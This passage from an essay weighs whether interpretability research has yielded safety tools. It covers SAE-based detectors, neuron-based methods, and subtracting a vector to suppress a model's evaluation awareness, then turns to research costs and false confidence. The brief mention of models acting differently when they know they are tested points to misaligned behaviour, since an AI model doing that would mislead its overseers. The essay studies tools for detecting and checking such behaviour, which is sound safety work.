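It is hard to say how much the J-lens contributed to this. One could test its contribution by choosing the neurons again without it and checking whether they work less well. The same question arises for any claim that science led to a safety tool, and the tool should be compared, like any other safety gain, with what people would have built anyway. A defender of basic research could say that subtracting a vector to suppress evaluation awareness makes sense only if models represent concepts as directions,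 which scientists had to discover. A sceptic could reply that an engineer might have tried the subtraction without any theory and seen that it worked.

The most convincing evidence would be a scientific claim that predicts where a new tool will beat the usual one before anyone has tried it. The prediction that SAE-based detectors would be more robust was such a claim, and it mostly failed. Shone and Dunlap's work is a more successful case. In a companion piece, they argued that neurons are easier to interpret than people had assumed, and then they tested whether neurons could be useful without training. Since the same researchers wrote both, it isn't clear how much of the theory came before the tests.

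Science can also explain why a tool disappoints. If Cammarata is right that neurons were mostly readable all along, the field spent years building SAEs to untangle neurons that needed little untangling. Proxy tasks had already shown that SAEs often lost to simpler methods, but not why. Cammarata found an explanation after many months of studying individual neurons and circuits, work that would have been hard to justify with a two-week check. But curiosity-driven work also produced the original mistake, when he and Olah misread a single circuit, and their interpretation went largely unchallenged for years. Someone required to find a second example might have caught the mistake much sooner.

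### What the research costs

Knowledge that helps a developer make a model safer can also help make it more capable. Goodfire's work at OpenAI includes debugging training runs, and a developer who understands why a run went wrong can fix a dangerous behavior or just waste less compute. Interpretability researchers have also proposed using their methods to make models faster and to improve training in general. There is little sign so far that interpretability has driven AI progress, but that is partly because it hasn't been very useful, so the risk should grow if the methods improve.

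Better understanding could also lead to wider use of AI. Amodei notes that companies avoid using AI for some high-stakes financial and safety-critical work because nobody can set firm limits on its mistakes. In some cases the law rules it out, as with mortgage assessments, where lenders must be able to explain their decisions. Amodei counts wider use as a benefit of interpretability, and it may well be one, but its effect on harm is less certain. If a tool cuts the rate of serious errors by 40% but doubles the number of decisions AI makes, the total number of serious AI errors rises by 20%. Whether people are better off then depends on how often humans got the decisions that AI took over wrong.

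The loss of researchers' time is probably larger. Every researcher who spent 2024 on SAEs could have worked on something else, such as better tests or ways to limit what an untrustworthy model can do. A long-standing sceptic commented under the Google DeepMind post that the outcome had been entirely foreseeable, and blamed a culture that deferred too much to a few admired researchers. The commenter had left interpretability off a list of unsolved safety problems in 2021, so this wasn't only hindsight. But counting the time as lost assumes that these researchers would have done equally good work elsewhere, and some of them came to AI safety because interpretability interested them. Nanda and colleagues find it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded. They think the researchers' skills are useful for many other safety problems, which would make the time already spent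 less of a loss.

False confidence is harder to quantify. An explanation of what happened inside a model can feel more solid than a test result, which was part of the field's original appeal. After years of using both white-box and behavioural methods, the Google DeepMind team no longer thinks that working with internals is inherently more rigorous. A developer who still thinks so might trust a reassuring white-box result over a worrying behavioural one, without knowing how often either method misses a flaw.
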